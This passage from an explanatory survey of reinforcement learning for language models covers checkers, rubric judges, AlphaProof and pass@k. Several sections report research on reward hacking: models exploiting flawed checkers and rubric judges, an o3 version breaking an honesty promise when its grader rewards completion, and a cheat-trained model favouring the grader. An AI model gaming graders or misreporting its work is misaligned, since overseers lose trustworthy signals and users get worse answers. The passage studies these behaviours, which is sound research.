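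The team then trained five small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts with conditions of this kind. After training, the models met the conditions on 45 per cent of test prompts on average, up from 27 per cent, but the judged quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. In all three pairs of released Olmo 3 models that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version after RLVR also met more conditions and gave worse answers than the version before it. The judges were language models with biases of their own, but few readers would dispute that an answer such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4" is bad.

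### Images, model size and the choice of algorithm

Checking is harder when the evidence is in a picture. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A second also looked for keywords from a reference answer. A third added a keyword check on whether the answer described the image correctly. A much larger model then judged which answers were hacks:

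| Model and reward | Hacks, clear cases | Hacks, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, form only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 2 billion, with reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 billion, with image keywords added | 27.7% | 36.7% |
| 32 billion, form only | 18.3% | – |
| 32 billion, with reference answer | 11.9% | – |

Adding the image check made the results slightly worse, because a model can mention the right objects without having looked for them. Larger models hacked less, but with the form-only reward the judge still rated 54.9 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. In several settings, hacks were more common among answers whose reward had risen than among all answers, which suggests that training created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

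The choice of algorithm also affected how often models hacked the reward. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that gave a large reward for one exact refusal phrase and penalised everything else. GRPO produced hacks in 48 to 53 per cent of answers, depending on model size, and RLOO, a related method, in 67 to 68 per cent. The form-only reward and the stress test were both deliberately bad, so these rates are better evidence of what makes hacking worse than of how common it is in commercial training.

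### How well repairs have worked

A checker's flaws are often easier to repair than a reward model's. Developers can read the program, write a test that exposes the flaw, correct the code and recheck every old answer. The renaming check is one such repair, and it removed the shortcut without rejecting valid rules. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes looking for flaws before training starts by fuzzing the checker, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts. Developers can't find a reward model's errors by reading its weights, and relabelling may only move the errors elsewhere.

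Another advantage of a pass-or-fail reward is that an exploit that fools the checker earns the same reward as a right answer, so a model that can reliably solve a problem gains nothing by cheating on it. This fits the train puzzles, where the shortcuts were concentrated at the levels where the real rule was hardest to find. A reward model, by contrast, can score an exploit higher than any good answer, and training then moves the policy away from good answers it could already write.

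The advantage of being able to repair a checker is smaller when there are many checkers. One answer-matching program may work for a whole set of mathematics problems, but every programming problem needs its own tests, and the tests for each problem can have a different gap.

Developers also have to know that something is wrong, and they cannot tell from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations in which the checker gives identical verdicts, but every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training proceeds identically in both, so an alarm that relies only on the record would go off equally often in each. Someone has to supply more information, if only by reading some of the accepted answers.

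Their own repair uses such audits. When an audit finds that an accepted answer is wrong, the program adds a correction to the next update to make that answer less likely. It first removes the part of the correction that would slow the growth in accepted answers, and the rest moves probability from wrong accepted answers to right ones. In the digit task, the team trained the same starting model again with this correction. The model got 97.2 per cent of its answers right when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter, compared with 2.2 per cent after training without the correction. However, one kind of mistake accounted for the errors, so a few audits covered nearly all of them, and a model with hundreds of different tricks would need far more audits.

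Yoon and colleagues kept their checker and added a second signal, in a method they call CALIF. It asks how probable the answer would be, according to the frozen starting model, if the prompt contained only the question and not the extra condition. An answer such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4" would be very improbable. When the team rewarded this probability directly, the model learned to repeat itself, since repetition is easy to predict. They therefore set limits using two answers from the starting model, one written with the condition and one without:

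- below the first answer's probability, the reward is the checker's score;
- between the two, an answer that meets at least one condition gets a bonus of 0.1;
- above the second, the reward is zero.

CALIF raised the share of prompts on which the models met the conditions from 27 to 35 per cent, less than half of the gain from training on the checker alone, but average quality stayed at 4.6 out of 10. On three other benchmarks, which graded answers against written criteria, models trained with CALIF beat the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with ordinary RLVR beat them in 14.

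For images, Yao and colleagues found that a vision-language model worked better than a keyword list for judging evidence, and that using the model reduced hacking. They tested the keyword list on the safety questions and the model on chart questions, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Do models learn to seek reward?

All of these repairs address particular flaws. A model might also learn a more general strategy, called reward-seeking, of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one whose goal is to do the task whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

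Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they compared how often each copy used the style in question:

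gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party does)

Here logit(x) is log[x / (1 − x)], and a positive gap means that the model favors the grader. The documents had to mention both parties, because when they described only one party's preference, models tended to respond as if other parties shared it.

The team applied the method to saved versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength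 of the trend varied between sets. Results for comparisons between parties other than the grader changed little.

Learning to exploit tests seems to strengthen the tendency. In the same study, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a LessWrong post by vigji (December 2026), reports trying the same method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and finding no such effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in size and training, so the two findings can both be right.

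Theory gives some reason to expect reward-seeking to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which says that a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with success, even if nothing rewards the trait itself. Suppose a fifth of a model's solutions start by considering what the grader will check, and that these pass 60 per cent of the time while the others pass 50 per cent of the time. If the next round copies the solutions that passed, the trait's share rises by

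0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.52 ≈ 0.03

where 0.52 is the overall pass rate. That takes it from 20 to 23 per cent, and ten such rounds would take it to 61. In a small simulation with GRPO, the equation closely tracked the spread of a trait that played no part in the reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Thinking about the grader can help on every task, while a trick that exploits one test suite gets no reward elsewhere. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. Adding more kinds of task, a common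 remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, could therefore increase reward-seeking.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons and gave the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, has warned that models rewarded for high scores may learn to exploit the grading instead of helping people.

One result is mildly reassuring about how far such habits spread beyond graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. The model cheated on many other graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, just as the ordinary version did. It complied with such requests only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view.

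## Rewards for work no program can check, 2025–2026

A program cannot check a summary, a joke or an answer to a vague question about installing Python software, because there is no single correct answer to compare it with. Karpathy gave all three as hard cases in 2024. Since 2025, researchers have tried to base rewards for such work on something more informative than a prediction of which answer people would like. Some split the grade into a list of criteria, some train reward models to reason in writing before they score, and some give the grader a good answer for comparison. The grader is still a language model in nearly every case, and is usually called a judge.

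### Grading against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. To get the rubrics, they gave GPT-4o or o3-mini the question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training the policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria each answer met. The reward was the weighted share:

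r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A program that checks a mathematics answer is the special case with one criterion. GRPO then trained the policy in the usual way.

One question in the data is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shortens the seven criteria but keeps the weights the team gave them in training. The two answers are invented. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

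| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Calls the acidosis severe and urges caution | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
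| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Points out of 5.3 | | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Reward | | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The table lets a developer see exactly why B won and where the method is weak. If the judge overlooks the missing lower dose and credits A with the fourth criterion because the steps are there, A's reward rises to 0.45. An answer that meets all seven criteria but adds a false claim about another drug gets a perfect 1, because no criterion covers that claim.

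Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten. This worked better than the weighted sum, but it leaves no record of how the response did on each rubric item.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to 130,000 ordinary user requests. The researchers had small models write answers of varying quality, then asked a much larger one, Qwen2.5-72B, to list the ways an answer could fail. Each became a weighted yes-or-no question. The large model then scored two new answers 25 times on every question, and the researchers averaged the scores. For questions that code can settle, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they also ran a short program. The answer with the higher weighted total became the preferred one in DPO training.

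In one test, a judge scored translations of "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, it gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a string of stray words and symbols from several languages. When asked separately whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the correct translation 95 and the string 0. Narrow questions leave a judge less room for error. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) points out that it is easier to tell whether an answer recommends seeing a professional than whether it is good.

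### Reward models that reason before scoring

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a reward model that writes an explanation before naming the better of two answers to a prompt. It first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and compares the answers against it. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution.

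Some versions were first trained to imitate about 8,700 written judgements from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while others started from a model that could already reason at length. All were then trained with GRPO, with a reward of +1 when the verdict matched a preference label and −1 when it did not. This is the same method as RLVR, except that it uses preference labels as the correct answers.

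In an example from the paper, someone asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 gives accuracy 40 per cent of the weight and marks one answer down for including vision loss, on the grounds that this is not a typical symptom. That is debatable, because the disease can damage the retina, but a doctor reading the judgement could spot the problem, which a bare score would have hidden.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that writes its own principles for each prompt, uses them to criticise the answers, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. Because its text varies between runs, developers can run it many times and add up the scores. With 32 runs, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, which separates similar answers more finely. A second reward model discards the half of the critiques that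 look least reliable.

The principles have to be good, however. When GPT-4o wrote its own without special training, its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons went from 76.1 to 75.9 per cent. It rose to 77.8 per cent when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts, but they had to know the correct verdicts to do this.

### Comparing with a reference answer

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends RLVR's use of answer keys to fields such as medicine and economics, where an expert's answer may run to several sentences and a correct answer may be worded differently. A reward model takes the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, and scores how well the two answers match.

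*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses references to help a judge choose between two answers to an open-ended request, where a good answer may look nothing like the reference. Adding the reference to the prompt helped only a little. Telling the judge how to use it worked better, for example by checking facts against it and discouraging material that goes beyond it.

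They first trained a small model to imitate 60,000 references that DeepSeek-V3 had generated for about $40. The small model then wrote five answers to each request and judged all ten possible pairs itself, with access to the reference. The best and worst answers became a training pair for DPO.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) removes the judge from the scoring. A language model extracts essential keywords from the reference and writes small programs that test for the reference's style, and code then scores the answers. This restores the speed of a checker, but a keyword search does not check whether the sentence around the keyword is true.

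### Gains over ordinary reward models

The next table compares these methods with reward models that output only a number. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length.

| Method and test | New method | Ordinary reward model | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists, IFEval | 78.6% | 76.0% | Programs |
| Checklists, AlpacaEval | 37.1% | 41.5% | A language model |
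| RM-R1, average of three benchmarks | 81.5% | 78.8% | Labelled pairs of answers |
| DeepSeek-GRM, average of four tests | 72.8% | 68.6% | Labelled answers |
| References, AlpacaEval | 73.1% | 73.9% | GPT-4 |
| References, Arena-Hard | 58.7% | 58.6% | GPT-4o |

The gains are modest and uneven. Checklists helped most on instructions with several conditions. On FollowBench, a benchmark of such instructions, the policy trained with checklists met every condition 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the policy trained with the Skywork reward model and 71.4 per cent before either kind of training. But the Skywork policy did better on general requests. RM-R1's whole advantage over the best ordinary reward model came from RM-Bench, which depends heavily on reasoning. RM-R1 scored 83.9 per cent there against the ordinary model's 70.9, but scored lower on the other two benchmarks.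 An ordinary reward model built on the same base as DeepSeek-GRM also beat it at picking answers whose correctness could be verified.

Tests of RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM measured how well they judge responses, which does not show whether a policy trained against them would improve. The checklist scores, for example, were less accurate than Skywork's on the RewardBench comparisons, but training on them produced the better policy on several benchmarks.

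Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric training with a baseline in which the same judge gave one mark out of ten without a rubric, rather than with an ordinary reward model. On 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against rubrics written by doctors, the policy scored 35.9 per cent after rubric training and 23.9 per cent with the baseline. It scored 31.7 per cent when the judge was given the reference answer but no rubric, and 32.0 per cent when the rubrics were written without the reference answer, so each helped and the combination worked best. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its biases would have looked better than it was. The relative gain on GPQA-Diamond was smaller, at 7 per cent, but it is easier to trust because that test has multiple-choice questions with an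 answer key.

In the reference experiment, a small model judged its own answers during training, and GPT-4-family models did the final judging. That separation helps, but the references came from DeepSeek-V3, whose answers the final judges rated very highly. Some of the gain may have come from learning a style that scores well with those judges.

Rubrics can also supplement a checker. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes one study in which combining rewards from a checker for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone. Another study used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that a checker would have accepted.

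### How far the hard cases divide into smaller questions

Developers can read a rubric's criteria, find the one that caused a bad result and rewrite it. But a learned network still scores answers against the criteria, and people still choose the criteria or the model that writes them.

Dividing a grade into separate criteria helps more with some tasks than others. It works for much of the quality of a summary, because a judge can check whether each main point appears and whether the article supports each sentence. For the vague installation question, a criterion might be that the answer includes a question about the user's operating system. A judge can also check whether a joke is short and has a punchline, but most of the grade depends on whether it is funny, which can't be divided into smaller criteria. Shi and colleagues found something similar with references, which helped substantially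 with coding and mathematics but much less with creative tasks for one of their two models.

### Exploited rubrics and judges

The first checklist experiments showed signs of reward hacking. Models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested answer instead of the answer itself. To prevent this, the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

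Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics. On the model's medical answers before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 per cent.

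Every 25 steps, the team measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share rose from 39 to 65 per cent, so the judge's average accuracy before training was a poor guide to how often it would be wrong about what the policy learned next. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 with the weaker judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from that judge kept rising. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving when training ended.

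In about a third of the judges' errors, as in the bicarbonate example, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same.

A better judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. When GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training on medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

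Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the decline stems from the rubrics, which gave about 90 per cent of their weight to including something and less than 9 per cent to being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than every way in which an answer can go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to their results, perhaps because the model-written ones were too vague to be useful. The panel is made up of language models, and the team ran each experiment only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the number of false claims in the answers rose during training, so differences in taste don't fully explain the decline.

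*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in the reward largely average out over many updates because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. But if the reward is biased towards long answers, or towards answers that assure the reader they meet the criteria, the policy can learn to produce those answers.

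A policy can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge is given the correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answers. The model still learned to exploit the judge, and its true reward collapsed. Their gradient penalty prevented the collapse.

Other repairs change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes removing random criteria at each training step, which makes any one weakness harder to exploit. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Removing 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria worked best, but this method cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

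Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write as though the rubric were in its prompt. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's marks.

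### Retraining the judge

New labels on the agent's latest play had stopped reward hacking in the Atari games, and researchers have begun to update judges in a similar way. For example, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a judge on the policy's own answers, but this training requires tasks with known answers.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) needs only reference answers. The judge learns to tell references from the policy's latest answers, and the policy's reward is the probability the judge gives to its answer being a reference. If the policy starts padding its answers, the next version of the judge learns to recognise the padding and gives those answers less reward. The method holds back some of the judge's updates, since a judge that recognised every answer immediately would give the policy nothing to learn from. But the judge can also recognise an answer that is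 clearly better than the references, so that answer would lose reward too. The policy is therefore trained to match the references, much as AlphaGo's first network was trained to match human moves.

Retraining can also fail without being noticed. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its judge may adapt to each other until they share blind spots.

### The ceiling set by the judge

By the earlier calculation, a judge who is right 84 per cent of the time adds 0.38 standard deviations of quality with each choice. Suppose the policy then learns to write wrong answers that the judge cannot tell from good ones. When choosing between the two, the judge is right 50 per cent of the time and the gain is zero. If the judge slightly prefers the wrong answers and is right only 40 per cent of the time, each choice lowers quality by 0.11 standard deviations, so further training makes the answers worse.

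Asking the judge more often does not solve this. If each vote on a pair has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 33 independent votes is right about 88 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right only 12 per cent of the time. Voting like DeepSeek-GRM's makes a judge more consistent, including on pairs where it is usually wrong.

But this ceiling applies to a judge working without help, and there is good evidence that help can raise it. Shi and colleagues found that giving 11 language models reference answers raised their average agreement with human choices from 73.7 to 79.1 per cent. The weaker judges generally gained most. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2 to 69.6 per cent, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6 to 85.9. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, reference answers edited by people improved even the strongest judges they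 tested.

Models also judge answers more accurately when the task is divided into parts. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers approved by clinicians with copies that a model had made subtly worse, and judges of every size were better at telling them apart when given a rubric. RM-R1, which solves a problem before judging the answers to it, picked the better mathematics answer 91.8 per cent of the time on RM-Bench, compared with 73 per cent for the best earlier model.

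The evidence for tools is more mixed. The checklist method scored 75.3 per cent on FollowBench with both programs and a judge, 73.8 with the judge alone and 73.6 with programs alone. But when training started from a model with no instruction training, the method worked better without the programs.

The models that Shi and colleagues trained with references written by DeepSeek-V3 still performed well below DeepSeek-V3 itself. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model scored 58.7 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.9. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to write references for them, so they need human experts or results measured in the world, such as whether the Python software in Karpathy's example installed.

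## What AlphaGo-style learning requires of language models, 2025–2026

Programs that check answers brought language models closer to having a reward like AlphaGo's, at least on tasks where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. But AlphaGo Zero also had a search that improved on its first guesses, a training target for every move, opponents that were always about as strong as itself, and a way to find moves no human had taught it. Language models have some of these, and researchers disagree about how much the others matter.

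### One result and 150 moves

The result of a game carries at most one bit of information. If a program wins with probability w, the average is

H = −w · log₂ w − (1 − w) · log₂(1 − w)

The result of a game provides 1 bit of information on average when the players are evenly matched, and less as the result becomes predictable. The same formula, binary entropy, applies to a checker's verdict on a model's answer. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, a verdict provides 0.29 bits on average. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, the average is about 0.01 bits, even if the answer runs to thousands of tokens.

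Andrej Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A person who solved a problem after several wrong turns would review the work and ask which parts had helped, but training reinforces the wrong turns too.

For every move, AlphaGo Zero's search produced probabilities that the network was trained to match. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the search's 1,600 simulations visit them 160, 240 and 1,200 times, the search's probabilities are 10, 15 and 75 per cent. Training shifts the network's scores for the moves in proportion to the differences, −0.50, −0.15 and +0.65. The third move becomes more likely even if the program plays it and loses, whereas a policy gradient that used only the result would make it less likely.

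These targets contain no new facts about Go, since the program computes them from the rules and its own estimates. But the final network played much better with search. Silver and colleagues gave it an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice and 5,185 when it searched. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

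Ordinary RLVR does not use AlphaGo-style tree search. DeepSeek tried this kind of search while developing R1 but abandoned it. Text can branch in too many ways at each token, and limiting the branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also could not train a value network good enough to guide the search.

A majority vote among several of the model's answers is a simple alternative, and it is often more accurate than the model's first answer, as it was for R1-Zero. A developer could train the model to give the majority answer, but this would reinforce the error on problems where the most common answer is wrong.

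### Tasks of the right difficulty

In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the player, so games stay close, but a fixed set of problems gets easier as a language model learns. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times and sampling eight solutions per problem. The share of problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 per cent. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems kept rising, from 69 to 77 per cent, but its accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72 per cent.

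Since GRPO also learns nothing from problems that the model never solves, developers need a steady supply of problems in between.

Joining easier problems together can produce harder ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds problems whose second part depends on the answer to the first. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these two-part problems solved 74 per cent of three-part ones, compared with 46 per cent after ordinary training.

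*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, had the model write its own problems. Each concerns a short Python program. The model has to predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write the program from examples. A Python interpreter checks the answers. If the model solves a share s of its attempts at a problem, the reward for having written it is

1 − s, or 0 if every attempt fails

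A problem solved once in eight attempts receives a reward of 0.875, while a trivial or impossible problem receives none. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained without any human-written problems, gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively on an average of coding and mathematics tests.

The models had already learned from a great deal of human code and mathematics, so they started with more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did. The method also needs a task that a program can check. A model that solves harder puzzles of its own making is better at something useful only if the puzzles resemble useful work, whereas a Go program that beats its latest version is better at Go itself.

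### AlphaProof

The closest match to AlphaGo Zero among language models is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi.

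People had written few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A mistranslation does less harm than a wrong answer in an answer key, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove the altered statement. AlphaProof searched over possible proof steps, and each proof that Lean accepted became training data for the language model. It worked through millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

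AlphaProof continued training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, learned from the ones it could prove, and repeated this until it found a full solution. The variations gave it practice at a difficulty close to its current ability, as a well-matched opponent does.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with the contestants is loose because people translated the problems into Lean and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems. Nature Asia (2025) reported that the researchers acknowledged limits on other kinds of difficult problem.

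Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so someone still has to check that.

Later systems suggest that AlphaZero's particular search is not essential. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Harmonic's Aristotle used tree search to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. On the 2025 Putnam, a university competition with 12 problems, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and two other systems solved all 12. One of them, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026), is Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, with tools for working in Lean. MiniMax's *MaxProof* used a learned verifier instead of Lean and an evolutionary search instead of tree search, and still passed the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO.

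### Answers the model never tries

A model can't learn from a good answer it never samples. If a language model playing chess chooses the same move 95 per cent of the time, then in 66 per cent of groups of eight samples, all eight will be that move. The model learns nothing from those groups, however good the checker is.

*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by listing the allowed moves in the prompt. If the best move is not among the samples, the program deletes the sampled moves from the list and prompts the model again. This improved both puzzle-solving and full games. However, a chess engine supplied the scores that identified the best move. The method also benefits from the short list of legal moves in a chess position, whereas nobody can list all the possible next steps in an argument.

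### Measuring what a model can do at all

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes answers they could already write more likely. Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 80 per cent of attempts and the second never. Its average score on the two is then:

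| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| 8 | 32% | 50% |
| 64 | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but given enough attempts the original solves more problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on new ones, and on an easier set called MATH-500:

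| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the score however many attempts were allowed.

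Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could classify, and the trained model for four of six. The coding results showed the same trend, and few programs pass a whole test suite by luck.

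Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible texts. Random text would almost never earn a reward, so a language model has to start from pretraining, and pretraining then keeps its answers close to the kinds it can already produce.

### Replies from longer and more selective training

One reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

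Chen and colleagues argue that a falling average can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it within 256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot improve pass@256, but it can narrow the model's range of answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their data, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

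After training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found a similar balance, with standard training losing 6.3 per cent of problems and gaining 5.4 per cent. Chance explains some of the gains. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries will fail 256 times in a row 60 per cent of the time, so if it solves the problem on a later test, it may appear to have learned it.

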